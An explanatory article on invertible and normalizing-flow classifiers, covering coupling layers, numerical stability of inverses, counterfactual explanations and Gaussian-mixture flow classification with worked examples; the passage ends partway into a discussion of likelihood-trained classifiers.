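# Invertible and flow-based classifiers, and whether invertibility makes them interpretable

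## What is an invertible classifier, and why might it be easier to interpret?

An invertible classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, usually images, into classes, and nearly all of its computation can be run backwards. Anyone who has the network can take the numbers on which it bases a decision and compute the exact input that produced them. Ordinary classifiers lack this property. A network that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased may be right almost every time even though nobody, including the people who trained it, can say what in a particular X-ray led to the decision. Since the late 2010s, several groups of researchers have argued that invertibility can help explain such decisions, because one can alter the numbers until the decision changes, run the network backwards, and look at the resulting image.

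### The feature map and the head

A neural network classifier has two parts. The long first part, the feature map, turns the input into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The last step, the head, turns the feature vector into one score for each class. Such a score is a logit. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, describe an invertible classifier in these terms and compute the logit of class k as

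logit of class k = wₖ · z + bₖ

Here z is the feature vector, wₖ is a list of weights, one per feature, and bₖ is a constant. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so logits of 2 and 0 become 88 and 12 per cent. With two classes, a single logit is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) uses a head of this form.

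A head like this is linear, so each feature adds its own contribution to the score regardless of the other features' values. Any complexity in the classifier is in the feature map.

### What an ordinary network discards

Most feature maps lose information. A rectified unit, the most common non-linear step in image networks, replaces every negative number with zero, so −3 and −0.1 become indistinguishable. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in a small block, often two by two, and discards the other numbers and the position of the largest. Many networks also reduce the total number of values. ResNet-50, a standard image network, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers, and passes 2,048 features to its head. Any continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one must send many different images to the same feature vector.

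Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, report a widespread belief that deep networks succeed by progressively discarding information irrelevant to the label. The difficulty of recovering images from a network's inner layers supported this belief. To test it, they built a network that discards no information. Instead of pooling, as an ordinary network does, it halves the image's height and width and stacks the displaced numbers as extra channels. It classified ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, about as well as comparable ordinary networks, which shows that a network can classify well without losing information along the way.

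The head still discards a great deal of information, because giving two different photographs the same label means ignoring the differences between them. An invertible classifier confines all of this information loss to the head, a short final step that people can write down.

### One-to-one maps and their inverses

A map is one-to-one if no two inputs share an output. The kind of map useful for images and features must meet stricter conditions. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) requires that the map have an inverse and that both be differentiable, which means roughly that small changes on one side produce small, smoothly varying changes on the other. Mathematicians call such a map a diffeomorphism. The two spaces it connects must have the same number of dimensions, so in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy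 Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) give their network's head 150,528 features, one for each number in the image. They also require the inverse to be efficient to compute.

A miniature example has two input numbers and two features:

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁²

The input (2, 3) gives the features (2, −1). The input is easy to recover because z₁ equals x₁, and adding the square of z₁ to z₂ gives x₂. Real invertible networks stack many layers of this kind, called coupling layers, with a small neural network in place of the square.

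Being one-to-one is a weaker property than having such an inverse. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard transformer language models almost surely have this property, meaning that different prompts produce different internal states. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons. The internal states therefore determine the text, and the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers the text one position at a time, trying words from the vocabulary until the internal state matches.

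This differs from an invertible image classifier because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their internal states are isolated points in a continuous space. If one of these states is changed slightly, the result generally doesn't correspond to any prompt. In a network like the miniature one, every feature vector has a corresponding input, even if no real image ever produced that vector, though the input may not look like anything recognizable. The argument for interpretability depends on the vectors that no real image produced, because it works by editing features.

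### The change-of-variables formula

Many invertible classifiers are also normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is an invertible network whose training makes the data, once in feature space, follow a simple known distribution such as a bell curve. Papers on flows usually call the feature space the latent space. Because the map is invertible, the simple distribution of the features fixes a distribution over inputs as well:

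log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

The left side is the logarithm of the probability density of the input x. On the right, log p(z) is the log-density of x's feature vector z under the simple distribution, and log |det J| corrects for stretching. Chen (2026) calls this last term the "volume correction" in *How Generative Models Generate*.

A one-dimensional example shows why the correction is needed. Let the network be z = 2x, and let the feature z follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 0, z is also 0, where its density is 0.40, so log p(z) is −0.92 in natural logarithms. J is the rate at which z changes with x, here 2, and log 2 is 0.69. The sum is −0.23, which corresponds to an input density of 0.80, twice the feature density. Inputs between 0 and 0.1 become features between 0 and 0.2, and the two intervals must have the same probability because they contain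 the same cases. The input interval is half as wide, so its density has to be twice as high. Without the correction, the total probability of all inputs would be one half instead of 1.

With many dimensions, J becomes the Jacobian matrix, a table of how fast each feature changes with each input number. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map scales a tiny volume. In the two-number example above, that factor is 1 because the map slides points up and down without changing areas, so the correction vanishes. When layers follow one another, their factors multiply and the logarithms of those factors add. *Tutorial 9*, a University of Amsterdam course notebook by Lippe, therefore computes the correction for a deep flow by keeping a running total as the image passes through the layers.

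Inverting a network does not require a density, but having one makes it possible to build a generative classifier, which models how likely the image is under each class and picks the class by weighing those likelihoods. Mackowiak and colleagues point out that such a model can distinguish an image that fits two classes equally well from one that fits neither, whereas ordinary class probabilities add up to 1 in both cases. The model's classification head is also simple. Each class has a mean in feature space, and when the classes are equally common, the model picks the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

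### The argument for interpretability

Most of this work aims to explain a classifier's output with a counterfactual, which is a changed version of an input that the classifier scores differently. The term implies nothing about causes in the world. For example, a counterfactual X-ray shows what would have changed the network's output, which may have nothing to do with the patient's disease. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Assent and Iosifidis, 2021) presents counterfactuals as a way to explain black-box classifiers. It uses an invertible network to compute a counterfactual with a formula, whereas competing methods search for one, sometimes running the classifier a thousand or more times.

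Zhuang et al. and Sixt et al. both rely on roughly the following argument, though no single paper sets out every step.

1. The features keep everything that was in the input.
2. The head is simple: a weighted sum, or a comparison of distances to class means.
3. A person can understand a simple head in feature space. The boundary between two classes is flat, and the shortest way across it is known.
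4. The exact inverse carries that understanding back to the input.
5. So the decision can be shown as an input: the picture that the classifier would have scored differently, next to the original.

To illustrate these steps, suppose the miniature network has a head whose logit is z₁ + z₂, with class A for positive values and class B for negative ones. The input (2, 3) has features (2, −1) and logit 1, so it belongs to A. Subtracting 1 from each feature gives (1, −2) and a logit of −1, which is class B. The inverse maps these features to the counterfactual input (1, −1). The boundary is a straight line in feature space, where crossing it took two subtractions, but in input space it is the parabola x₂ = x₁² − x₁. For a real network, the input-space boundary would be a surface too complex to write down or draw.

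An ordinary network can't be run backwards from features to an image, so that step needs a separate method. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem for classifiers that explain a label by the image's likeness to a prototype, a learned point in feature space that represents something typical of the class. To show the prototype, earlier designs either trained a second network to draw an approximate picture of it or displayed the training images that landed nearest. Either can mislead, because quite different images may share one point. An invertible network produces the picture by running the classifier's own computation in reverse, which Sixt and colleagues regard as the main advantage over separately trained image generators.

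The first premise fails in the galaxy classifier from *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (Cao, Krieger and colleagues, 2025), which places an invertible flow after an ordinary encoder that compresses the image. Counterfactuals that turn a round galaxy into a cigar-shaped one are longer and thinner, as expected. But counterfactuals that turn one kind of spiral galaxy into another look very similar to the originals. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the compression, which removes fine structure such as spiral arms before the image reaches the flow, so inverting the flow cannot recover it.

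When the whole feature map is invertible, the first two premises hold by construction. The third and fourth are less secure than they look. We can know that a boundary is flat and which direction is perpendicular to it without knowing what a step in that direction means. The inverse maps a point in feature space back to an image, but a person still has to work out what changed in the image and why that affected the score.

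### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Much of the disagreement about these classifiers comes from different uses of the word "interpretable". *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on tools for examining explanations, repeats Lipton's older warning that interpretability is not a single property and that improving one aspect of it does not guarantee improving another. For invertible classifiers, it helps to distinguish three meanings.

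In the weakest sense, a classifier is interpretable if the input can be recovered from its features. Invertible networks have this property by design, up to rounding error, but it does little by itself to make a network understandable. A network that shuffled the pixels in a fixed order would be invertible but no easier to follow. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the layers of their network resemble a Feistel cipher, a classic layout for encryption, and people design ciphers to be both reversible and unreadable.

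In a stronger sense, a classifier is interpretable only if its explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the classifier computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They write of models that supposedly explain themselves: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." This caution applies to generative classifiers, which Mackowiak and colleagues suggest are explainable by nature, with no need for a separate explaining algorithm.

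However, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that tests several kinds of explanation, researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for scores that measure how much each part of an input mattered. The scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the interventions must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. Counterfactuals from invertible networks may fail the second condition, because the edited features may lie outside the region that training images map to. The computation is still exact there, but its relevance to real images is doubtful.

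In the most demanding sense of interpretability, a person can use the explanation to answer a question about the classifier, such as whether it relies on an animal's colour. Sixt and colleagues asked participants this sort of question in a user study. A faithful explanation may not help with such questions. For example, a printout of every parameter describes the computation without error, but a person can't learn anything useful from it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

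*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a test that avoids this problem by checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a related input. Random highlights would fail it because they don't indicate how the answer would change with the text.

Each meaning requires different evidence. A small reconstruction error shows that the input can be recovered. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to check it against something they already know about the classifier, such as a misleading cue they planted in its training data. Testing whether people can use an explanation requires experiments with people, even if the reconstruction error is small.

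## How are exactly invertible classifiers built, and does the inverse hold in practice?

An invertible classifier consists of layers that can each be undone. Undoing them in order from last to first recovers the image. Each layer must also be flexible enough for the network to classify well.

### Coupling layers

Most invertible classifiers use coupling layers, which split their input into two halves and use one half to change the other. Zhuang and colleagues split the channels into x₁ and x₂ and compute

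y₁ = x₂ + F(x₁) and y₂ = x₁

where F is a small neural network. The inverse is

x₁ = y₂ and x₂ = y₁ − F(x₁)

This is an additive coupling layer. Suppose each half is a single number, and F doubles positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For the input (3, 5), F(3) is 6, so the output is (11, 3). To recover the input, we read x₁ = 3 off the second output, compute F(3) = 6 again and subtract it from 11 to get 5.

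F loses information, since F(−1) and F(−3) are both 0, but the layer is still invertible because it also passes x₁ on unchanged. For example, the inputs (−1, 5) and (−3, 5) become (5, −1) and (5, −3), which are still different. The inverse first recovers x₁ and then computes F(x₁), so F itself doesn't need to be invertible. It can contain rectified units, convolutions or almost anything else, as long as its output has the right shape.

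One such layer changes only half of the input. The halves also swap places, so the next layer changes the other half. A second layer with the same F would turn (11, 3) into (25, 11), and both of these outputs depend on both original inputs.

An affine coupling layer multiplies as well as adds:

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are small networks that need not be invertible either. If the factor exp(s(x₁)) is 0.5 and the shift t(x₁) is 6, the input (3, 5) becomes (3, 8.5). The inverse subtracts 6 from 8.5 and divides by 0.5 to recover 5. This division is always possible because an exponential is never zero. *Robust Image Self-Recovery against Tampering using Watermark Generation with Pixel Shuffling* (2025) mixes the two types in blocks that update one half by addition and the other by multiplication and addition.

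The multiplication is especially important in normalizing flows. Additive layers never change volumes, so the correction term in the change-of-variables formula is always zero, which restricts the densities a flow can represent. In an affine layer, the correction is the sum of the outputs of s, which in this example is log 0.5, or −0.69.

Other layers go between the coupling layers. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), a widely used flow, has 1×1 convolutions, which multiply the channel values at each pixel by a learned matrix, mixing the two halves. Multiplying by the inverse matrix undoes this. Batch normalization subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result. Zhuang and colleagues undo these steps in reverse order using the same constants.

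### Pooling without loss

An ordinary classifier gradually shrinks the image by pooling, which saves computation and lets later layers take in larger regions. Pooling discards values, so an invertible network has to rearrange them instead. Zhuang and colleagues do this with a wavelet transform. For example, if a block of four pixels has 9 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 3 in the bottom row, the simplest wavelet, called Haar, replaces them with their average, 6, and three contrasts: 1 for left against right, 2 for top against bottom, and 0 for one diagonal against the other. Adding these numbers gives the top-left pixel, 6 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 9, and changing some of the plus signs to minus signs gives the other three pixels.

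The transform turns each channel into four images of half the height and width. Zhuang and colleagues apply it once before the first coupling layer, so that a colour image's three channels, which can't be split into equal halves, become twelve.

The discrete cosine transform does the same job by describing a block of pixels as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from flat to finely striped. On two-by-two blocks it gives the same four numbers as the Haar wavelet, up to scale. *Multi-Scale Invertible Neural Network for Wide-Range Variable-Rate Learned Image Compression* (2025) lists both among the invertible transforms common in traditional image compression. The transform loses no information, but compressed images lose detail because the compressor then rounds the transformed numbers.

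### From saving memory to keeping everything

The first reversible classifiers, introduced in *The Reversible Residual Network* (Gomez, Ren and colleagues, 2017), were designed to save memory, not to be interpretable. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works from the last layer to the first and needs the values each layer computed. Storing all these values can make the computer run out of memory when the network is deep. If each layer's values can be recomputed from the next layer's, most of them don't need to be stored.

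Each block of a residual network, or ResNet, adds a correction to its input, giving y = x + F(x). Gomez and colleagues rebuilt these blocks as pairs of additive coupling steps and called the result a RevNet. During training, the RevNet recomputes the blocks' inputs from their outputs instead of storing them, so its memory use for stored values doesn't grow with depth. They trained a 600-layer version on a single graphics processor, though very slowly. The recomputation adds about a third to the arithmetic of training and about half to the running time. On ImageNet, the RevNet misclassified 23.10 per cent of images, and a ResNet of similar size misclassified 23.01 per cent.

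A RevNet is not invertible from end to end. It keeps a handful of ordinary layers that shrink the image and lose information, and during training the computer simply stores the inputs to those layers. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced them with the invertible rearrangement of pixels and so obtained the i-RevNet, which is invertible all the way to the head. They trained two versions and compared them with ordinary networks on ImageNet:

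| Network | Feature map | Error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | not invertible | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | reversible in part | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet with padding | one-to-one | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet without padding | invertible in both directions | 26.7% | 29 million |

The version that is as accurate as the ResNet has about seven times as many parameters. Jacobsen and colleagues widened it by adding channels filled with zeros near the start, so its feature space has 301,056 dimensions, twice as many as the image. Every image still has its own feature vector, but most feature vectors no longer correspond to any image. This matters for explanations that edit the features and run the network backwards, because the padding channels will generally no longer be zero. If we discard them, the remaining image doesn't have the features we chose, and the classifier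 may score it differently. The smaller version has no padding, so every edited feature vector corresponds to its own image, but its error is two percentage points higher.

### Invertible residual networks

Coupling layers constrain the architecture because they have to leave half of the input unchanged. In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) showed that an ordinary residual block, y = x + g(x), is also invertible if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs, so a constant below 1 means g always brings points closer together.

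This makes the block one-to-one. If two different inputs x and x′ gave the same output, the difference between g(x) and g(x′) would have to cancel the difference between x and x′, so g(x) and g(x′) would be as far apart as x and x′. That is impossible because g always brings points closer together.

There is no formula for the inverse. A program finds it by repeated correction, starting from the guess x = y and then computing

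new guess = y − g(old guess)

until the guess stops changing. For instance, let g(x) = x/2, so that the input 2 gives the output 3. Starting from 3, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, and the error halves each time. In general, if L is the Lipschitz constant, the error after n steps is at most Lⁿ/(1 − L) times the size of the first correction, so a smaller constant makes the inversion faster.

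To keep the constant below 1, Behrmann and colleagues estimate during training how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scale the matrix down if the estimate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.9, their network misclassified 6.78 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The same network misclassified 6.69 per cent without a limit and 8.71 per cent with a stricter limit of 0.5. These networks also pad their input, from 3 channels to 16, so they have the same difficulty with edited features.

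Behrmann and colleagues could not recover CIFAR-10 images when they ran the same procedure on the network without the limit. However, a network without the limit was invertible after training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. So an ordinary residual network may happen to be invertible, but it is hard to predict when.

With the limit in place, 5 to 20 corrections per block made the reconstruction error too small to see, and inverting 100 images took less than a second. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025), which applies these networks to reconstructing signals from measurements, similarly found that 10 to 20 corrections were enough in most cases, although its experiments usually ran 50 to 100 to be safe.

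### Where the information is finally lost

All of these networks end in a head that discards most of what the earlier layers preserved. In the unpadded i-RevNet, the 150,528 features form 3,072 channels of 7 by 7 values. The head averages each channel, which removes 98 per cent of the dimensions, then applies a ReLU to the 3,072 averages and combines the results into 1,000 class scores. Shuffling the 49 values within a channel would therefore leave every score unchanged, even though the shuffled features would correspond to a different image.

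Zhuang and colleagues leave out the rectified unit. Their head takes an average and then a weighted sum, which they merge into a single matrix because both steps are linear. Converting the logits into probabilities then loses one more piece of information, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

These losses make it impossible to recover a unique image from a classifier's output. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that works backwards from class probabilities through an ordinary classifier. It can recover the logits only up to an additive constant, and where a weight matrix has discarded directions, it fills them in at random. An invertible classifier avoids this guesswork only when the inversion starts from the full feature vector.

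### How exact is "exact"?

Chen writes that a flow made of a finite number of invertible layers guarantees an exact inverse "under its assumptions". One assumption is exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Researchers therefore usually test the inverse by computing an image's features, inverting them, and comparing the result with the original.

Zhuang and colleagues reconstructed images using a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The distance between original and reconstruction was about 10⁻⁶, far too small to see. Jacobsen and colleagues measured the error relative to the size of the image and found an average of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on ImageNet photographs and 5 × 10⁻⁶ on random noise images, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

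These are good results, but both networks use additive coupling, and both tests start from the features of an actual input. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that the i-RevNet's features respond strongly to small image changes in some directions and hardly at all in most others. For a typical photograph, 10,000 of the 150,528 directions accounted for 97 per cent of the total response. The inverse must therefore greatly enlarge small differences along the weak directions, which is a reason for caution.

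Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed how this can make a mathematically correct inverse fail in practice. Their simplest example is a stack of affine layers, each of which multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight layers, two inputs that were 1 apart are 0.00000001 apart. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven digits, so the computer may well store the same value for both. Inverting each layer multiplies any error by 10, so inverting all eight multiplies a rounding error by a hundred million and makes the reconstruction useless.

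The inverse multiplies rounding errors by at most its Lipschitz constant. Behrmann and colleagues proved that an additive layer has a limit on this factor that holds for every input, provided that F has a finite Lipschitz constant. An affine layer has no such limit, because the effect of changing x₁ depends on the size of x₂, which can be arbitrarily large. Invertible residual blocks have a limit of 1/(1 − L), but it is of limited use for a deep network. If L is 0.5, each block can double an error, and 54 blocks, the number in the CIFAR-10 networks above, could in the worst case multiply it by more than 10¹⁶. Actual networks stay far below this worst case, so measurements are more informative than the bound.

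### Which inputs break the inverse

Behrmann and colleagues trained several coupling networks to classify CIFAR-10. An affine network reached 89.07 per cent accuracy, but its reconstructions overflowed to infinity. It shrank changes to its input by a factor of about 500 billion in at least one direction. An additive network of the same design reached 89.73 per cent and remained invertible, with a reconstruction error of 0.043. When they replaced its 1×1 convolutions with channel shuffles, the error fell to 0.00011. Additive coupling therefore doesn't guarantee an error of 10⁻⁶, because the other layers also affect the error. Accuracy alone would not have revealed any of these failures.

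Classifiers are especially prone to this problem because they benefit from shrinking differences that are irrelevant to the class, and ordinary classification training doesn't limit how far they shrink them. The overflowing affine network complicates Jacobsen and colleagues' conclusion that classifiers needn't discard information, because it kept everything in theory but compressed some of the information so far that rounding erased it.

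Training a network as a normalizing flow helps, because the volume correction in the training objective heavily penalizes shrinking any direction close to zero. But the penalty acts only at the training images. Behrmann and colleagues took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a Residual Flow, a normalizing flow made of invertible residual blocks, and tried to reconstruct images of other kinds:

| Images | Glow: share that overflowed | Glow: error on the rest | Residual Flow: error |
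|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| tinyImageNet photographs | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Random noise, three kinds | 100% | none left | 0.002 to 0.017 |

The Residual Flow never overflowed, but on CIFAR-10 its inverse was several hundred times less accurate than Glow's. Glow inverts familiar images very precisely but may fail on others, whereas the Residual Flow is moderately precise on both.

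Inversion can fail even on familiar images. Pixel values are whole numbers, and flow training adds a random fraction to each one to make the data continuous. Behrmann and colleagues searched these fractions for versions of a training photograph that an affine flow reconstructs badly. They found versions of face photographs that looked the same as the originals but whose reconstructions contained invalid numbers. The same search against a Residual Flow produced only errors that disappeared with more correction steps. The comparison slightly favours the Residual Flow, because the researchers had too little memory to run the search against its full inverse and used a shortened version.

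### Why edited features are the hard case

A round trip only tests feature vectors that the network has just computed from an image. Counterfactuals come from edited vectors, so a small round-trip error is little evidence that the inverse works for them.

Behrmann and colleagues' closest test to inverting edited features used feature vectors drawn at random from the flow's simple distribution instead of vectors computed from images. An affine flow trained on faces turned several of these vectors into images with invalid pixels. On CIFAR-10, an affine flow was also unstable on random samples, but an additive flow was stable. Edited features usually stay closer to real ones than random samples do, so inverting them may fail less often, but this isn't guaranteed.

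Even in exact arithmetic, a small edit to the features can cause a huge change in the image. Suppose someone edits the features of the overflowing affine classifier, and the edit has a component of one millionth along the direction that the network shrinks by a factor of 500 billion. To a first approximation, the inverse turns that component into a change of 500,000 in the image, where normal pixel values span a few units. The resulting image would be a correct inverse of the edited features but useless as an explanation.

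A milder version of this occurs in the unpadded i-RevNet, whose inverse works well. Jacobsen and colleagues interpolated linearly between the features of pairs of images and inverted the points in between. The resulting pictures were mostly recognizable but noisy, even when the two original images differed only slightly. Rounding error was negligible in this network, so the noise is part of the images that have those features.

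Numerical failure is easy to detect. After inverting an edited vector, one can run the resulting image through the classifier and check that it produces the intended features and score. *Inverting Neural Networks* includes such a check as the last step of its algorithm. The check should use the image as displayed, because clipping pixel values to the displayable range also changes the features. An image that passes may still be noisy or hard to read, but the classifier does give it the stated score.

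### Remedies

The remedy that takes the least compute for a classifier is to add the normalizing-flow objective to its training with a small weight. In a coupling network, the volume correction takes almost no compute. With a weight of 10⁻⁵, the affine classifier that had overflowed became invertible, with an error of 0.0013, and its accuracy rose slightly to 89.71 per cent. A larger weight of 10⁻³ reduced accuracy to 83.28 per cent.

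Behrmann and colleagues also tried penalizing instability directly. They nudged an image slightly, measured how far its features moved, did the same for the inverse, and penalized large movements in either direction. This stabilized the affine classifier, which reached 89.47 per cent accuracy. Applying the penalty at every training step tripled the training time, but applying it at every tenth step added 26 per cent and worked about as well.

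Both methods stabilize the network around its training data. That is enough to save memory during training, the original purpose of reversible networks, but counterfactuals need stability further from the data, which has to come from the architecture. One option is to keep the multipliers in affine layers between 0.5 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, so that no layer can more than halve a value. This made the flows more stable, but it didn't stop failures far from the data or in the search for bad versions of face photographs. Additive layers with a limit on F, or invertible residual blocks, guarantee stability but are somewhat less flexible.

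Gomez and colleagues suggested a way to make the inverse literally exact. If the computer stores the values passing through an additive layer as multiples of a fixed small step, and rounds the output of F to the same step, then addition and subtraction involve no rounding error. The inverse would then subtract exactly what the forward pass added, however unstable the network is, but it could still enlarge an edit.

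### What newer architectures change

Some recent work makes exact inverses more flexible or faster. An affine layer can only shift and scale each number. Gerdes and Cheng (2026), in *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows*, replace this operation with smooth curves that can stretch one region and compress another while still having an inverse formula. One of their curves is

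h(x) = x + λx / (1 + x²)

in its simplest form, and it is invertible whenever λ lies between −1 and 8. Finding x from h(x) means solving a cubic equation, for which a formula has existed since the sixteenth century. The curve also approaches a straight line of slope 1 for large x, so it leaves distant points almost where they were. In a coupling flow fitted to a two-dimensional spiral, the best of their curves fitted the data more closely than affine layers or splines, which are curves made of joined pieces. They did not test classifiers.

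*Fast & Efficient Normalizing Flows and Applications of Image Generative Models* (Nagar, 2025) extends invertible convolutions from single pixels to 3×3 neighbourhoods. A convolution usually pads the image with zeros on all sides, but Nagar pads it on one side only. With suitable weights, a program can then solve for the original pixels one after another. Nagar also gives a parallel algorithm that speeds this up.

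Other models replace layers that have exact inverses with a differential equation. Diffusion models and flow matching follow this equation in many small steps to turn images into noise. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, 2026) compared flow matching with a coupling-based invertible network on the design of gas-turbine combustors, and flow matching performed clearly better. In principle one can follow the equation backwards, but the computer only approximates each step. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) shows that the equation can amplify these small errors into visibly wrong reconstructions, and *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) describes the same problem in a related family of models. Replacing the layers with an equation therefore does not eliminate the exploding inverse.

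In *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace the exact inverse with a second network trained to approximate it in a single pass. The exact inverse of their starting model, a version of the recent transformer-based flow TARFlow, takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 sequential steps. The approximate inverse is up to a hundred times faster and produces better-looking images than the exact one.

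This clearly helps with generating images, but it removes the reason for using an invertible network to explain a classifier. Lu and colleagues train the second network partly to produce realistic images and to remove noise. If an edited feature vector corresponds to a noisy, unnatural image, the exact inverse will show that image, but the learned inverse may instead produce a realistic image that has different features.

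## How does a normalizing flow classify?

A normalizing flow assigns a density to every image, but it has no classes. The usual way to make it a classifier is to replace the single bell curve in feature space with one bell curve per class. Training moves the features of each image towards the curve for its class, and the model assigns a new image to the class whose curve fits its features best.

### One Gaussian per class

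A Gaussian is a bell curve in any number of dimensions. The Gaussian of class y has its centre at the class mean μ_y and unit variance, which means that it spreads equally in all directions with a standard deviation of 1. Its log-density at a feature vector z is

log p(z | y) = −½ ‖z − μ_y‖² + constant

where the bar means "given", ‖z − μ_y‖² is the squared distance from z to the class mean, and the constant is the same for every class. Added together, each weighted by how common its class is, these curves form a Gaussian mixture. The log-density of the image x itself also includes the volume correction:

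log p(x | y) = −½ ‖z − μ_y‖² + log |det J| + constant

This describes how likely the image is within a class, but a classifier needs to know how likely the class is for a given image. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y) / Σ p(k) p(x | k)

The sum runs over all classes k, and p(y), the prior, is the share of images that belong to class y. The factor |det J| depends on the image but not on the class, so it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The constant cancels in the same way, which leaves

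p(y | x) = p(y) exp(−½ ‖z − μ_y‖²) / Σ p(k) exp(−½ ‖z − μ_k‖²)

If all classes are equally common, the model predicts the class with the nearest mean. Hvilshøj and colleagues use this result to study the model's decisions using distances in feature space, without computing the volume correction.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, A with mean (1, 0) and B with mean (−1, 0). An image has the features (0.5, 2). Its squared distance is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 to A's mean and 2.25 + 4 = 6.25 to B's. Half the difference is 1, so A is e times as probable as B, and A's probability is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

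The prior can change this result. If B were three times as common as A, A's probability would fall to 0.48 and the model would classify the image as B, even though A's mean is still nearer.

The second feature adds 4 to both squared distances, so it cancels out of the decision, but it still affects the likelihood. If we changed it from 2 to 20, A's probability would remain 0.73, but the density of the feature vector would fall by a factor of about 10⁸⁶. We couldn't tell from the class probabilities alone that the image was now unlike anything in either class.

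Most features of a real flow classifier have no effect on which class it chooses. Ten class means differ from one another along at most nine directions, so a CIFAR-10 classifier of this kind uses at most nine of its 3,072 directions to choose a class. Movement along the rest changes only the likelihood.

Multiplying out the squared distance shows that the nearest-mean rule is a linear head in disguise. The distance equals ‖z‖² − 2 μ_y · z + ‖μ_y‖², and its first part is the same for every class. What remains can serve as a logit:

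logit of class y = μ_y · z − ½ ‖μ_y‖² + log p(y)

The weights are the class mean, and the other two terms form the constant. In the example, the logits are 0 for A and −1 for B, which again gives A a probability of 0.73.

With equal priors, the boundary between two classes is flat and bisects the line between their means at a right angle. No invertible map can arrange every data set around such a boundary. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) tested a flow on two classes in the plane, one forming a circle inside the other. The flow found a reasonable boundary but could not fit the data perfectly, because an invertible, continuous map of the plane keeps the inner circle inside the outer one, and no straight line can separate them.

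The cancellation also requires the network to compute the same features for an input regardless of which class is being considered. But some flows feed the class label into their layers. *SAFe* (2026), a method for spotting unfamiliar objects in images, combines such layers with learned class means. Such a flow has to run once for every candidate class, and each run produces its own feature vector and volume correction, so comparing distances is no longer enough.

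### Why likelihood training alone classifies badly

An obvious way to train the mixture is to make each training image as likely as possible under the Gaussian of its own class, but the resulting classifier does poorly on photographs. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a version of Glow this way in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019). It classified 96.9 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but only 56.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues used a different flow in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020). They got 38 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2 per cent on CIFAR-100, where guessing among the 100 classes would give 1 per cent.

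Fetaya and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the loss for an image x with label y into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

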